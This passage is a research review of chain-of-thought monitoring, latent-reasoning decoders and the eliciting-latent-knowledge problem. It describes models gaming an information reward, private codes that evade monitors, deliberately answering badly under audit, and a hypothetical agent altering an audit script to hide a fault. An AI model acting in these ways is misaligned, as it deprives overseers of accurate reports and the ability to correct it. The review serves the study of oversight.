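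The candid coding model also had the lowest information score of any coding model, at 0.002 nats after dividing by length, as expected if nearly all its attempts cheat in the same way. In Lean, the model trained on the task reward and the model trained on the true goal both scored 0.019, but the monitor was right 16.0% of the time for the first and 78.7% for the second. In coding and maths, the score and the monitor's accuracy did fall together during training against the monitor, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.87. Even so, a company that reported only the score would reveal little about how easy its model was to monitor.

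A monitor that could see the output could easily have caught some of this cheating. In one maths example, from a model trained with the monitor reward, the reasoning reached the correct answer of 285,714, but the model submitted −285,714. Contradictions like this gave hints away in the experiments by Ferreira and colleagues. Misleading reasoning is a bigger problem when an overseer has to decide before the model acts, or when the output is hard to check, as it is in Lean.

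### Telling the model about the reward

A model can make its answer predictable by copying it into the reasoning. In the Lean task, 53% of the chains from the model trained with the information reward contained the entire final output, compared with none from the model trained on the true goal. Anwar and colleagues think the model was mostly writing drafts, because the copied text typically began a little over halfway through the chain and the model sometimes revised it. When they removed all copied passages, the monitor's accuracy changed by no more than 1.5 percentage points on any of the three tasks.

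Those models may not have known enough about their training to exploit the reward deliberately. The researchers therefore trained GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open-weight model, for 500 steps on graduate-level science questions, using three prompts. One was an ordinary prompt, another stated that the evaluator rewards reasoning that makes the answer predictable, and the last explained the formula and how a model could exploit it.

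The share of chains with at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8% under the ordinary prompt to 55.1% when the prompt explained what the evaluator rewarded, and to 26.0% when it gave the formula. GPT-5.4-mini judged that the model was deliberately exploiting the reward in only 0.1%, 0.9% and 1.1% of cases, respectively. In one of these cases, the model wrote that repeating the answer "yields high MI" (mutual information). The judge had to infer intent from the written reasoning, so it could easily have missed a model that copied its answer for the reward without saying so.

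The average score rose from 0.051 under the ordinary prompt to 0.064 under the prompt that produced the most copying. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the gaming made no meaningful difference to this score, but the increase is about as large as the effect of the reward itself, since a model trained only for correct answers scored 0.039. Copying may have raised the score somewhat. Repeating the answer in the reasoning isn't harmful in the way that a false explanation is, but it doesn't help an overseer understand why the model chose that answer.

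The researchers argue that comparing attempts limits how much a model can gain by copying. If all 16 attempts give the same answer, repeating it earns nothing. To score highly, a model has to give different answers on different attempts and make each one predictable from that attempt's reasoning. This makes the reward harder to exploit, but it also conflicts with accuracy when a question has only one right answer. Under the ordinary prompt, the model got 81.6% of the questions right with the information reward, compared with 91.4% when trained only for correct answers. With the other two prompts it got 90% or more right, so the cause of the drop is unclear. The researchers found no sign that knowing about the reward led the model to vary its outputs artificially.

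### A code that only the model can read

The more serious weakness is that the score uses the model's own probabilities, $\pi$. It measures how well the model can predict its output from the reasoning, but an overseer reading the same reasoning may not be able to predict that output.

Suppose a model is equally likely to report a fault or conceal it, and its reasoning always includes one of two harmless phrases. One phrase means that it will report the fault, and the other means that it won't. Once the model has written a phrase, it gives the matching action a probability of 1. Without the phrase, the probability is 1/2, so the information is

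$$\log_2\frac{1}{1/2} = 1 \text{ bit}.$$

An overseer who doesn't know the code still gives each action a probability of 1/2 after reading the phrase, and so gains $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits. This reasoning would nevertheless count as perfectly informative under the reward. An overseer who recorded phrases and actions could soon work out this simple code, but a more complicated one might take far more examples.

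Anwar and colleagues looked for this problem in a fourth environment, where models solved simple equations and the monitor judged from the reasoning whether the answer would be right. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model five times with the information reward. In one run, the model wrote readable, complete reasoning and got nearly every answer right. In three runs, the model partly misled the monitor, for example by including a mistake in its reasoning that it ignored when answering. The remaining run had by far the highest information score, but the monitor couldn't follow the reasoning. In one example, the text discussed the cost of a journey instead of the equation, and the model still gave the right answer.

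This run shows that a high score and unreadable reasoning can occur together. But it is a single run of a small model whose accuracy collapsed, so it isn't evidence that models can already reason well in private codes. The collapse may also partly explain the high score, because answers that vary from one attempt to the next leave more for the reasoning to predict. A 7-billion-parameter model was more successful at misleading the monitor. In one version of the experiment, the monitor wrongly rejected 80% of the model's reasoning even with the information reward, while in another the reward almost fully restored the monitor's accuracy.

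### Measuring what an overseer can use

One remedy is to calculate the score with the monitor's probabilities instead of the model's. The score in the two-phrase example would then be zero, so the model would gain nothing from the code. Anwar and colleagues suggested this but did not try it, because they expected it to make the score harder to estimate and optimise.

This reward would also bring a monitor back into training, though in a less dangerous role than before. The monitor would predict what the model will do from its written reasoning. A model that described a general solution and then submitted hard-coded results would lose reward, however innocent its reasoning sounded. The main drawback is likely to be reduced capability. If the model is much better at the task than the monitor, some of its outputs will be hard for the monitor to predict even when the reasoning is clear, and the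 reward would discourage them.

The model could also serve as its own monitor, which removes the information gap because it can interpret its own reasoning as well as any other monitor could. Anwar and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model that had learned to reason in code was its own best monitor. However, the elicitation error remains, and it could be large if the model has an incentive to hide what it finds.

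Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, measure hidden content by its usefulness. They give the same reasoning to the model that wrote it and to a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know any private code. Both then answer a question chosen by the overseer, with and without the reasoning. If $I_{\text{model}}$ and $I_{\text{trusted}}$ are the improvements in their accuracy, the normalised gap is

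$$\tilde{\Delta} = 1 - \frac{I_{\text{trusted}}}{I_{\text{model}}}.$$

In the two-phrase example, reading the reasoning raises the model's accuracy at predicting the action from 50% to 100%, while the trusted model's accuracy stays at 50%. The gap is $1 - 0/50 = 1$, so none of the useful information is available to the trusted model.

The measure mostly behaved as intended. When one model reasoned about coin flips in private codewords, the gap was 0.92 with a trusted model that knew none of the codewords and 0.29 with one that knew some. Giving the trusted model more time to think reduced the gap, because it worked out some of the codewords. In a test with loan applications, a model's summaries revealed the decision through their tone, but another model could read the tone at least as well, so there was no positive gap.

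The result depends on the question the overseer asks. In one experiment, a cipher scrambled the letters in the reasoning but left the digits alone. There was almost no gap when the overseer asked what the answer would be, because the trusted model could still read the numbers, but the gap was large when the overseer asked whether the reasoning mentioned being in a test. An overseer who asked only about the answer would have concluded that nothing was hidden.

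The method also needs questions with known answers and a trusted model about as capable as the suspect model. For a company's most advanced model, such a trusted model may not exist. A weaker trusted model can gain more from ordinary reasoning than the suspect model does, which can mask a hidden message. Both models must also answer as well as they can. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues point out that a model could close the gap by deliberately answering badly when it suspects an audit.

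A developer with access to the model's internal vectors may be able to read encoded reasoning directly. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (Fang and Marks, December 2025) studied a 70-billion-parameter model that reasoned in a simple letter-substitution cipher and answered in English. Fang and Marks applied the logit lens, also used in the hint experiments, to the model's later layers. As the model wrote each scrambled word, the lens often showed the corresponding English word. They kept only the most confident tokens and had a small language model turn them into readable paragraphs. Neither the lens nor the small model had the cipher's key, but another model judged that the result recovered much of the original reasoning.

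Fang and Marks tested only one cipher, on 50 short questions such as what the capital is of the state where a famous author was born. Their model originally reasoned in English and learned the cipher through light fine-tuning, so its inner layers may have kept working in English. They warn that a code that emerged through reinforcement learning could be more complex and might not correspond to English words.

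## Decoders that explain hidden states in plain language

Explaining a vector that may never have stood for a word is harder than recovering scrambled words from a model's layers. Several research groups have trained language models to explain another model's internal vectors in ordinary sentences. These explanations are usually fluent and plausible, so it is hard to tell how much of an explanation came from the vector.

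### A classifier with an audit decoder

In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a safety classifier that reasons in latent states. RealGuard reads a user's request and an AI model's response, then decides whether the request is harmful, whether the response refuses it, and whether the response is harmful. An earlier classifier, GuardReasoner, writes about 270 tokens of reasoning before giving these verdicts. The team started with GuardReasoner and used Coconut's staged training to replace the reasoning behind each verdict with a latent state, one verdict per stage. The 8-billion-parameter RealGuard takes 57 milliseconds per case, compared with 792 for GuardReasoner, and is slightly more accurate.

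An auditor who wants an explanation can run a separate decoder, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that receives the conversation, the latent states and a marker for the verdict in question. The researchers trained it on GuardReasoner's training explanations, after using another model, Qwen3.5-27B, to cut them down to the sentences that mattered for each verdict. They blocked the decoder's gradients from reaching the classifier, so the decoder's training doesn't push the classifier to store readable steps it doesn't use, as training with generative reconstruction might, but it doesn't push the classifier to keep its actual reasons readable either.

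The table shows the results of removing parts of the decoder's input in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Qwen3.5-27B rated each explanation as acceptable or not. In a separate test, it had to predict the correct verdict from the explanation. The last column gives the F1 score for those predictions, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

| What the decoder reads | Classifier size | Acceptable | Verdict recovered (F1) |
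|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation and latent states | 3 billion | 86.45% | 83.87% |
| | 8 billion | 87.73% | 83.86% |
| Conversation only | either | 83.75% | 82.25% |
| Latent states only | 3 billion | 38.13% | 81.42% |
| | 8 billion | 58.95% | 82.07% |

A decoder with no access to the classifier's states wrote acceptable explanations 84% of the time. These explanations describe the conversation and give reasons someone might have for the verdict, so they can match the classifier's reasoning only by coincidence. Giving the decoder the states raised the figure by only three or four percentage points.

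Even that gain may have little to do with reasoning. A decoder that reads only the conversation has to predict the classifier's verdict, and the states may help simply by revealing it. The ablation doesn't include a decoder given both the conversation and the verdict, which would be a useful comparison. The results for latent states alone fit this explanation, because the judge recovered the verdict almost as well as before but rejected many of the reasons. This is weak evidence, though, since the judge could also use the conversation to work out the verdict.

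The number of latent states is another reason for doubt. In training, the third state replaces the reasoning about whether the response is harmful. In use, the classifier stops as soon as it is confident enough, and the 8-billion-parameter version averaged between 1.0 and 1.4 states on the five test sets for harmful responses. The decoder can explain the verdict on the response even when the classifier never produced the third state. The first state might contain reasoning about all three verdicts, but nobody has checked.

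The judge was told to accept an explanation if it broadly agreed with the conversation and gave enough support for a judgement. People who checked 386 explanations using the same criteria agreed with the judge 95% of the time. Neither the judge nor the people compared the explanations with the hidden states. In one failure, a user asked whether the heart drug digoxin is fatal and the assistant said it isn't, which is dangerously wrong. The classifier passed the response as harmless, and the decoder's explanation was that the response "provides factual information". An auditor can't tell from this whether the classifier treated the false claim as true or didn't assess it at all. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation can be useful to a reviewer without being causally faithful.

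### Reading back the reasons for a refusal

In *Resolving the Security-Auditability Dilemma with Auditable Latent Chain-of-Thought Alignment*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) moved safety reasoning out of text to protect it from attackers. A model that reasons about whether to refuse a request is harder to trick, but an attacker who can read the reasoning can use it to improve the next attempt. In one test, adaptive attacks succeeded 76.3% of the time when attackers could read the reasoning and 25.9% when they couldn't. Hiding the text from users doesn't remove the risk, because the model can still copy from it into its reply. In one example, a model decided in its hidden text not to explain how to make an explosive, then repeated some of the chemistry in its reply.

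Their method, ALCA, uses a probe to detect when the next reasoning step will concern safety. The model then produces six latent states in place of that step and resumes writing. To read the step, a supervisor gives the model those states along with a special vector from its training, and the same model writes out the reasoning. The vector works as a key because no user can type it. ALCA is also trained by generative reconstruction, with the model as its own decoder, but here the decoder's loss shapes the states. Across three models, attacks succeeded 9.0% of the time on average, compared with 21.7% for models that reason about safety in text and 58.2% for models with no defence.

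To test whether the hidden reasoning was still auditable, Wang and colleagues turned off latent mode so that the model wrote its safety reasoning as text. They compared this text with the readout from a normal run and found a semantic similarity of 0.96, where 1 is the maximum. Two measures of shared wording gave 0.86 and 0.91.

These scores show that the model can regenerate the expected text from its states, but not that the reasoning in the text led to the refusal. The model learned both kinds of output from the same reference reasoning, so they could match even if it refused for another reason. For example, the probe switches the model into latent mode when a request looks harmful, so the model could learn to refuse whenever it has just produced latent states, whatever they contain. Reasons for refusing also tend to sound alike, so a readout from a different harmful request might have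 scored well.

One of the paper's ablations suggests that the model doesn't need readable states to refuse. A version trained without one of the losses still learned to resist attacks, though more slowly, but its readouts stopped matching the reference partway through training. Wang and colleagues describe the similarity score as a measure of honesty, but it only measures how similar texts are. In their auditability tests, they never edit a state so that it decodes as a reason to comply and then check whether the model complies. They concede that the explanation may differ from the model's "actual internal causal trace".

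### Asking questions about a vector

RealGuard and ALCA each train a decoder for one narrow job. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, wanted a decoder that could answer any question about a model's activations, the vectors it computes as it reads and writes. They took a copy of the model under study and trained it to accept activations as part of its prompt. The prompt contains placeholder tokens, and early in the network each placeholder's vector $h_i$ becomes

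$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|},$$

where $v_i$ is the activation to explain. The scaling gives the added vector the same length as the one already there.

The training set had about a million examples, and the researchers could get all the answers from the original text. In some, the oracle answered questions about the model's instructions, such as what tone they called for. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a passage, or predicted up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations.

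Karvonen and colleagues tested whether an oracle could report something that wasn't in the text. They used models that other researchers had trained to conceal information. One group of models outputs hints about a secret word but never the word itself. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. Another model receives a secret instruction in encoded form, and the oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

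Oracles often give wrong answers, and because they aren't trained to express doubt, a wrong answer can sound as confident as a right one. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes another problem, text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from an activation and bases its answer on that text. RealGuard has a similar problem, except that its decoder receives the conversation directly instead of recovering it from the activation.

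Karvonen and colleagues checked for text inversion by training models on facts about 100 fictional people, then giving them prompts that contained only a person's name. Oracles for the open-weight models correctly answered about 14% of questions about details such as the person's favourite food, up from 5% without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Oracles can therefore read some information that the prompt doesn't contain, but not reliably enough for an auditor to trust a single answer.

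### From a vector to text and back

The question itself can also lead an oracle to a false answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that rewording a question could change their oracles' scores by about 10%. When they asked one oracle about a model's answer on electronic locks, it gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

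Their alternative, developed at Anthropic, uses no questions. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both adapted from the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation $h$ into a description of up to about 500 tokens, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the description alone. If $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ is the average activation, the score is the fraction of variance explained:

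$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}.$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. When both parts began as plain copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained them on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model would be thinking about at a given point in a text. This brought the score to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from straying far from the style of the summaries.

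Editing the descriptions gives the best evidence that they capture something the model uses. Before Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a couplet, the descriptions mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote a description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. About half the time, this changed the rhyme as intended. In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the model gave even numbers because its instructions said they earned a reward. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description made odd numbers much more likely. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that this shows a causal connection. But they point out that the model may be responding to the added vector as it would to a new instruction, so the edit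 doesn't establish that the original state was a belief about rewards.

The method has also been useful in practice. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training examples with translated prompts and untranslated responses. In an auditing game, an AI auditor had to find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model without seeing its training data. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% without it, according to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

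Claims that a model has unstated suspicions are harder to verify. Anthropic reports that the descriptions indicated Opus 4.6 recognised a test on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The rate tended to fall when researchers made test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that a hidden state that only registered how artificial a prompt looked would have produced the same pattern.

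### What each direction of reconstruction leaves out

Generative reconstruction recovers the text of a reference step $S$ from the state $L$, while an autoencoder generates a description $D$ of the state and then recovers the state from it. As explained earlier, the first objective does not constrain $H(L \mid S)$. The second reduces $H(L \mid D)$, the uncertainty about the state that remains after reading the description. If reconstruction were perfect, this uncertainty would be zero, and any two different states would need different descriptions.

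The two states described earlier both decode as "5 × 8 = 40", but only one records that the user would prefer a small total. If a verbalizer gave both the same description, the reconstructor would have to return the same vector for both and would get at least one wrong. The verbalizer can therefore earn a higher reward by mentioning the preference. The verbalizer also doesn't need a reference solution, so developers can use it on tasks where nobody knows what the reasoning should look like.

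Real autoencoders fall well short of this ideal. At a score of 0.7, the reconstruction misses 30% of the variance, and a feature's share of the variance is a poor guide to its importance. If the preference for a small total accounts for 1% of the variance, leaving it out lowers the score by only 0.01. A stricter test would replace the original activation with the reconstruction and check that the model behaves as before. Engels and colleagues did something similar when they removed everything except a few likely tokens from DiffusionGemma's vectors.

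Some useful information earns no reward at all. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, show that when all vectors have length 1, the lowest expected error for a given description is

$$2 - 2\|\mu\|,$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The description "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but east and west average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the error stays at 2. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description, and trains it to remove the noise. Ruling out north and south then helps, and the verbalizer gets credit for it.

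### False details that help identify a state

In reconstruction training, a description scores well if it identifies the hidden state, whether or not it is true. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description that links a state to apologetic words such as "unfortunately" and adds that the model has decided to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may be able to find the right vector from the link to those words alone. An auditor wants to know about the decision, but the description could score just as well if that part were false.

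To measure how common false details are, Lek and colleagues took four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open-weight models and had another model compare each assertion in the descriptions with the source text. The text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the assertions. One source gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the description gave "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The last two surnames resemble the real one, which may have helped the reconstructor. The percentages don't directly measure errors about the open-weight model's thinking. The source text wouldn't mention that model's plans, so a correct claim about them might also count as unsupported.

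The same descriptions also contained a lot of real information. A reader model that saw only a description picked the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. An auditor therefore can't dismiss the descriptions as noise, which makes the errors harder to deal with. Themes that recur across neighbouring tokens are accurate more often than specific details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for these themes and confirming them by another method.

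More training may not stop decoders from making up claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, so they expected the rate of made-up claims to fall as training continued, but it stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open-weight models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. Flow-NLA slowed the increase in unsupported claims while keeping much of the gain in useful information, but it still doesn't directly reward true claims.

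### Wording that only the reconstructor understands

The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code. In early experiments without the initial training on summaries, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that some of the descriptions became garbled even as the reconstruction score rose. They looked for subtler codes in their finished autoencoders by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words. They still expect that enough training would produce a code.

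In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found such codes in a small artificial setting. The texts came from fixed templates, so the correct content of every activation was known. In all five standard training runs, the reconstructor came to depend on some false wording. A separately trained reconstructor that read the same descriptions largely did not depend on the coded wording, but it still depended on true claims. Auditors could use this comparison to look for codes in other autoencoders, although two reconstructors trained in similar ways might depend on the same code.

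By contrast, Dingeto found that the score in a released autoencoder mostly reflected the gist of the text. Changing a specific claim to a false one made the reconstruction noticeably worse in only about 2% of cases. This is a lower bound because the test isn't very sensitive, but a good overall score is still weak evidence for any particular claim.

Dingeto proposes training the model under study to keep chosen content readable by a simple linear probe, which can check what a verbalizer writes. In a 160-million-parameter model trained this way, a new probe could usually tell true claims from false ones, with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the training. When an adversary rewrote descriptions to include false claims while keeping the reconstruction score high, the probe still scored 0.95, while the probe for the model without this training fell to 0.51, about the same as guessing.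 However, the protected content was a list of words chosen in advance, so a developer would have to know what a model might hide in order to protect it.

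## The SmartVault thought experiment: a translator that says what people expect

A decoder can be right about everything its developers can check and wrong about the rest. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) used a thought experiment about a vault to explain how this could happen. The problem they described is known as ELK, after the paper's title.

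The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The AI that runs it uses a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people have to judge them by the video. A sequence that ends with a fake diamond on the pedestal, or a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, looks just as good on video as one that stops the thief. The search favours whatever leads to a reassuring video, so the AI can choose such a sequence without any wish to deceive.

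But the predictor must have represented the picture somehow, or it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show. Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Developers train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly about scenes where people can't be sure.

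### Two reporters with the same score

This training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator reports what the predictor's internal state represents. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond and checks whether that point is inside the room. The human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the internal state, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude. For a fact $Y$, the two answers are

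$$\text{translator: } \arg\max_y P_{\text{AI}}(Y = y \mid \text{what the AI observes}),$$

$$\text{simulator: } \arg\max_y P_{\text{person}}(Y = y \mid \text{video and actions}).$$

When people can tell what happened, both reporters give the same answers, so they have the same loss. When a picture hides a theft, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe. If people mislabel some of the training data, the simulator has the lower loss because it makes the same mistakes.

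Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved versions of both points. If the evaluator's mistakes follow a pattern that the AI can learn, every AI that performs optimally in training is a simulator. Even with perfect feedback, a training method that depends only on behaviour and doesn't favour any of the equally capable AIs may produce a simulator. The second result doesn't show how often this happens. Real training does favour some AIs over others. For example, neural networks tend to learn simple functions first, so the outcome depends heavily on which reporter is simpler. The proof also assumes that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which sets aside one of the hardest parts of the original problem.

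### From the vault to a reasoning decoder

Christiano and colleagues wrote about a video predictor and deliberately limited their questions to the outside world, leaving out what an AI is trying to do. Applying their argument to a decoder trained by generative reconstruction is therefore an inference, but the parts correspond closely. The latent state replaces the predictor's internal state, the decoder is the reporter, and written solutions supply the labels. A translating decoder prints the step the model took, while a simulating decoder infers the problem from the state and prints the step a person would write.

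Suppose developers train a decoder on problems like Carmen's puzzles, then use it on an agent that has to fix a payroll program. The program keeps failing its audit and is too large for anyone to check by hand. The agent can't find the fault, so it changes the audit script to stop reporting it.

| | Carmen's sudokus | Payroll program |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Multiplies 5 by 8 | Alters the audit script to hide the fault |
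| Translating decoder | "5 × 8 = 40" | "Stop the audit script from reporting the fault" |
| Simulating decoder | "5 × 8 = 40" | "Correct the rounding in the tax calculation" |
| Reference step for training | "5 × 8 = 40" | None |

If both decoders give the correct sudoku step a probability of 0.9, each has a loss of $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.11$ nats, so training doesn't favor either one. They differ on the payroll program, which has no reference step to train or test them on.

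The decoder's training labels are worse than the vault reporter's in one respect. The reporter is asked about the vault, and its labels describe the vault. An auditor wants the decoder to show what the model did, but the reference solutions used as labels describe only the problem. If the model miscalculates 5 × 8 as 45, training penalises a translating decoder for printing "5 × 8 = 45" and rewards a simulating decoder for printing "5 × 8 = 40". In Friedl and colleagues' terms, reference solutions reward truthfulness (saying what is true) rather than honesty.

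The reconstruction loss also trains the model, so it may bring the model's steps into line with the reference and make the two decoders agree again. But it can do this directly only for problems that have reference solutions.

A simulating decoder also needs a description of the problem. It may recover one from the latent state, and a decoder like RealGuard's gets it directly by reading the whole conversation. Language models are well suited to this kind of imitation because they are first trained to predict what people write. Christiano and colleagues worried that it would become unclear whether such models were using words to explain their own beliefs or to predict what a person would say.

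### Making simulation harder than translation

Christiano and colleagues tested possible solutions through a game in which one player proposes a training method and the other describes a situation where it would fail. One plausible counterexample is enough to reject a method, so a rejected method might still work most of the time.

One idea is to penalise complex reporters. A simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while a translator needs only a kind of dictionary between the AI's concepts and ours. But the dictionary can keep growing as the AI's concepts become less like ours, whereas the simulator's size depends on people. An AI that represents the world as atoms would need a long chain of definitions just to count the people in a room. The penalty might therefore favour translators in small models and simulators in more capable ones. Christiano and colleagues thought it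 more promising to limit the reporter's computation time, because a translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, but this has a similar weakness.

Developers could also penalise a reporter for depending on what people will see. The predictor works out the final video last, so a reporter that used only earlier results might have to look at the theft itself. This can fail if a robber first tampers with the camera so that it always shows the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. After the tampering, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain whether it is. A reporter under pressure to answer early can say "safe" at that point.

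Consistency checks compare answers across many cases. In two almost identical scenes, tampering might be obvious to people in only one, and a simulator would report it only there. On the payroll program, if a decoder prints "Correct the rounding in the tax calculation" but nobody's tax changes, something is wrong with the account. A simulator's false answers would have to fit together across a huge number of possible checks, and accurate answers might be easier to produce. The counterexample is a reporter that learns to pass whatever consistency checks people can apply. Christiano and colleagues describe their own argument for this counterexample as "very far from watertight", so whether consistency checks can work remains an open question.

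*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a recent version. Its AI states hidden variables as sentences, and training penalises it for giving them inconsistent probabilities. The AI also distinguishes whether something is true from whether a person would say it, which is the distinction between the two reporters. The paper describes this as a partial answer to ELK, limited to knowledge the model can put into words.

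### Rewarding answers that carry information

The Alignment Research Center invited other people to propose solutions and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes the one closest to a mutual-information objective, which rewards the reporter when a second AI can use the reporter's answers to guess the predictor's activations. A simulator seems to do badly at this because it gives the same answer whether the diamond is safe or a picture has replaced it. Natural language autoencoders, described in the previous section, use much the same idea.

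However, the reporter can pass on information without telling the truth. It can encode information in the wording of its answers, or in answers that people can't check. A decoder for the payroll agent could print "Correct the rounding in the tax calculation" when some hidden variable is high and "Correct the rounding in the pension calculation" when it is low. Both statements are false, but the second AI can learn something about the state from either one. This raises the mutual information between the text and the state without helping an auditor.

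Developers can make such codes much harder to use by removing variations in wording and requiring answers to be consistent with one another. The Alignment Research Center gave prizes to proposals with these protections because defeating them requires the additional pessimistic assumption that the reporter can find enough plausible details left unsettled by the evidence and the other answers. Cases of suspected tampering may offer many such details, since people already doubt the evidence.

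Other proposals compress the predictor's state, keeping what the reporter needs to answer questions and discarding what would let it predict the video. But if the questions use only human concepts, an efficient compression could store what a person would conclude and discard everything a person wouldn't understand. This compression may not be feasible to compute, so the counterexample is less certain than the one about hidden codes.

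### Cases where someone knows the truth

Another approach is to collect labels that an ordinary observer couldn't supply. Christiano and colleagues suggest having a person run the vault, try to fool colleagues who watch the video, and then say what really happened. Suppose the operator exploits one of a hundred software faults, while the observers think of three others and find nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observers would get the answer wrong. One that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred faults, would get it right, but would still miss an attack that relied on physics nobody understands. Giving people AI assistants lets them label more cases, but a reporter that imitates the assisted people would still miss attacks they can't understand.

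For decoders, the equivalent is to train models to take a hidden step that the experimenters know about, such as copying a hint or planning to alter a log. A decoder trained on these cases could learn to translate the planted steps and say what people expect everywhere else. ARC had a similar worry about training in simulated worlds, where the truth is known but what the system learns may not transfer to the real world.

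Known cases are more useful if developers keep them out of training. If a decoder fails them, that is good evidence that it doesn't translate reliably, but passing them doesn't prove that it will translate an unfamiliar plan. The model's own mistakes could provide an easy test. An experimenter would collect problems where the later steps show that the model had used 45 for 5 × 8, and check whether the decoder printed 45 or the correct answer, 40. Comparing several decoders is less informative, since they may agree because they are all simulators.

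### Experiments on hidden knowledge

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the vault into a data set. In each short program, a robber and a protector act on a list that initially contains a diamond, and three measurements check whether the diamond is still there. In some programs the measurements are wrong, for example because the robber takes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard. Researchers could train on simple programs with reliable measurements, but had to detect tampering in complicated ones. Four techniques did better than simple baselines, though not as well as a probe trained on the true answers.

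Another of their data sets contains stories about an AI that has to reach a profit target and may fool its auditor instead. Probes trained only on the reliable cases did worse than guessing at telling real success from faked success. Training on reliable cases alone is close to what Christiano and colleagues began with, and it generalised in the wrong direction. A probe trained on cases where the measurements disagreed did best.

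Results were better in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), which used models fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes trained on easy questions that the models answered truthfully could often recover the right answers to harder questions that the models got wrong. The best method closed 75% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, compared with 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training ones. The choice of layer can matter a great deal. Probes on the middle layers worked best, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's upcoming output instead of its latent knowledge.

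In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried to get honest behaviour from flawed feedback by telling the model how flawed the feedback was. The model had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit sum was right. Calling a wrong answer wrong earned 1 point, and agreeing with it earned $s$, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. The prompt stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. After training, the researchers told the model that the evaluator couldn't be swayed at all, a level it had never seen. It wrongly agreed 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without these descriptions. However, three of the nine training runs did not show this improvement.

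ARC had considered a similar proposal and expected the model to learn to imitate each kind of evaluator it was told about. Such a model could behave unpredictably when told about an evaluator better than any that had produced its training data. The sums don't test this worry very well, because whenever $s$ was below 1, contradicting a wrong answer already earned more than agreeing with it, so training had taught the model the behaviour the researchers wanted. People can also easily imagine a perfect judge of one-digit sums, but not a judge who understands everything a superhuman AI does.

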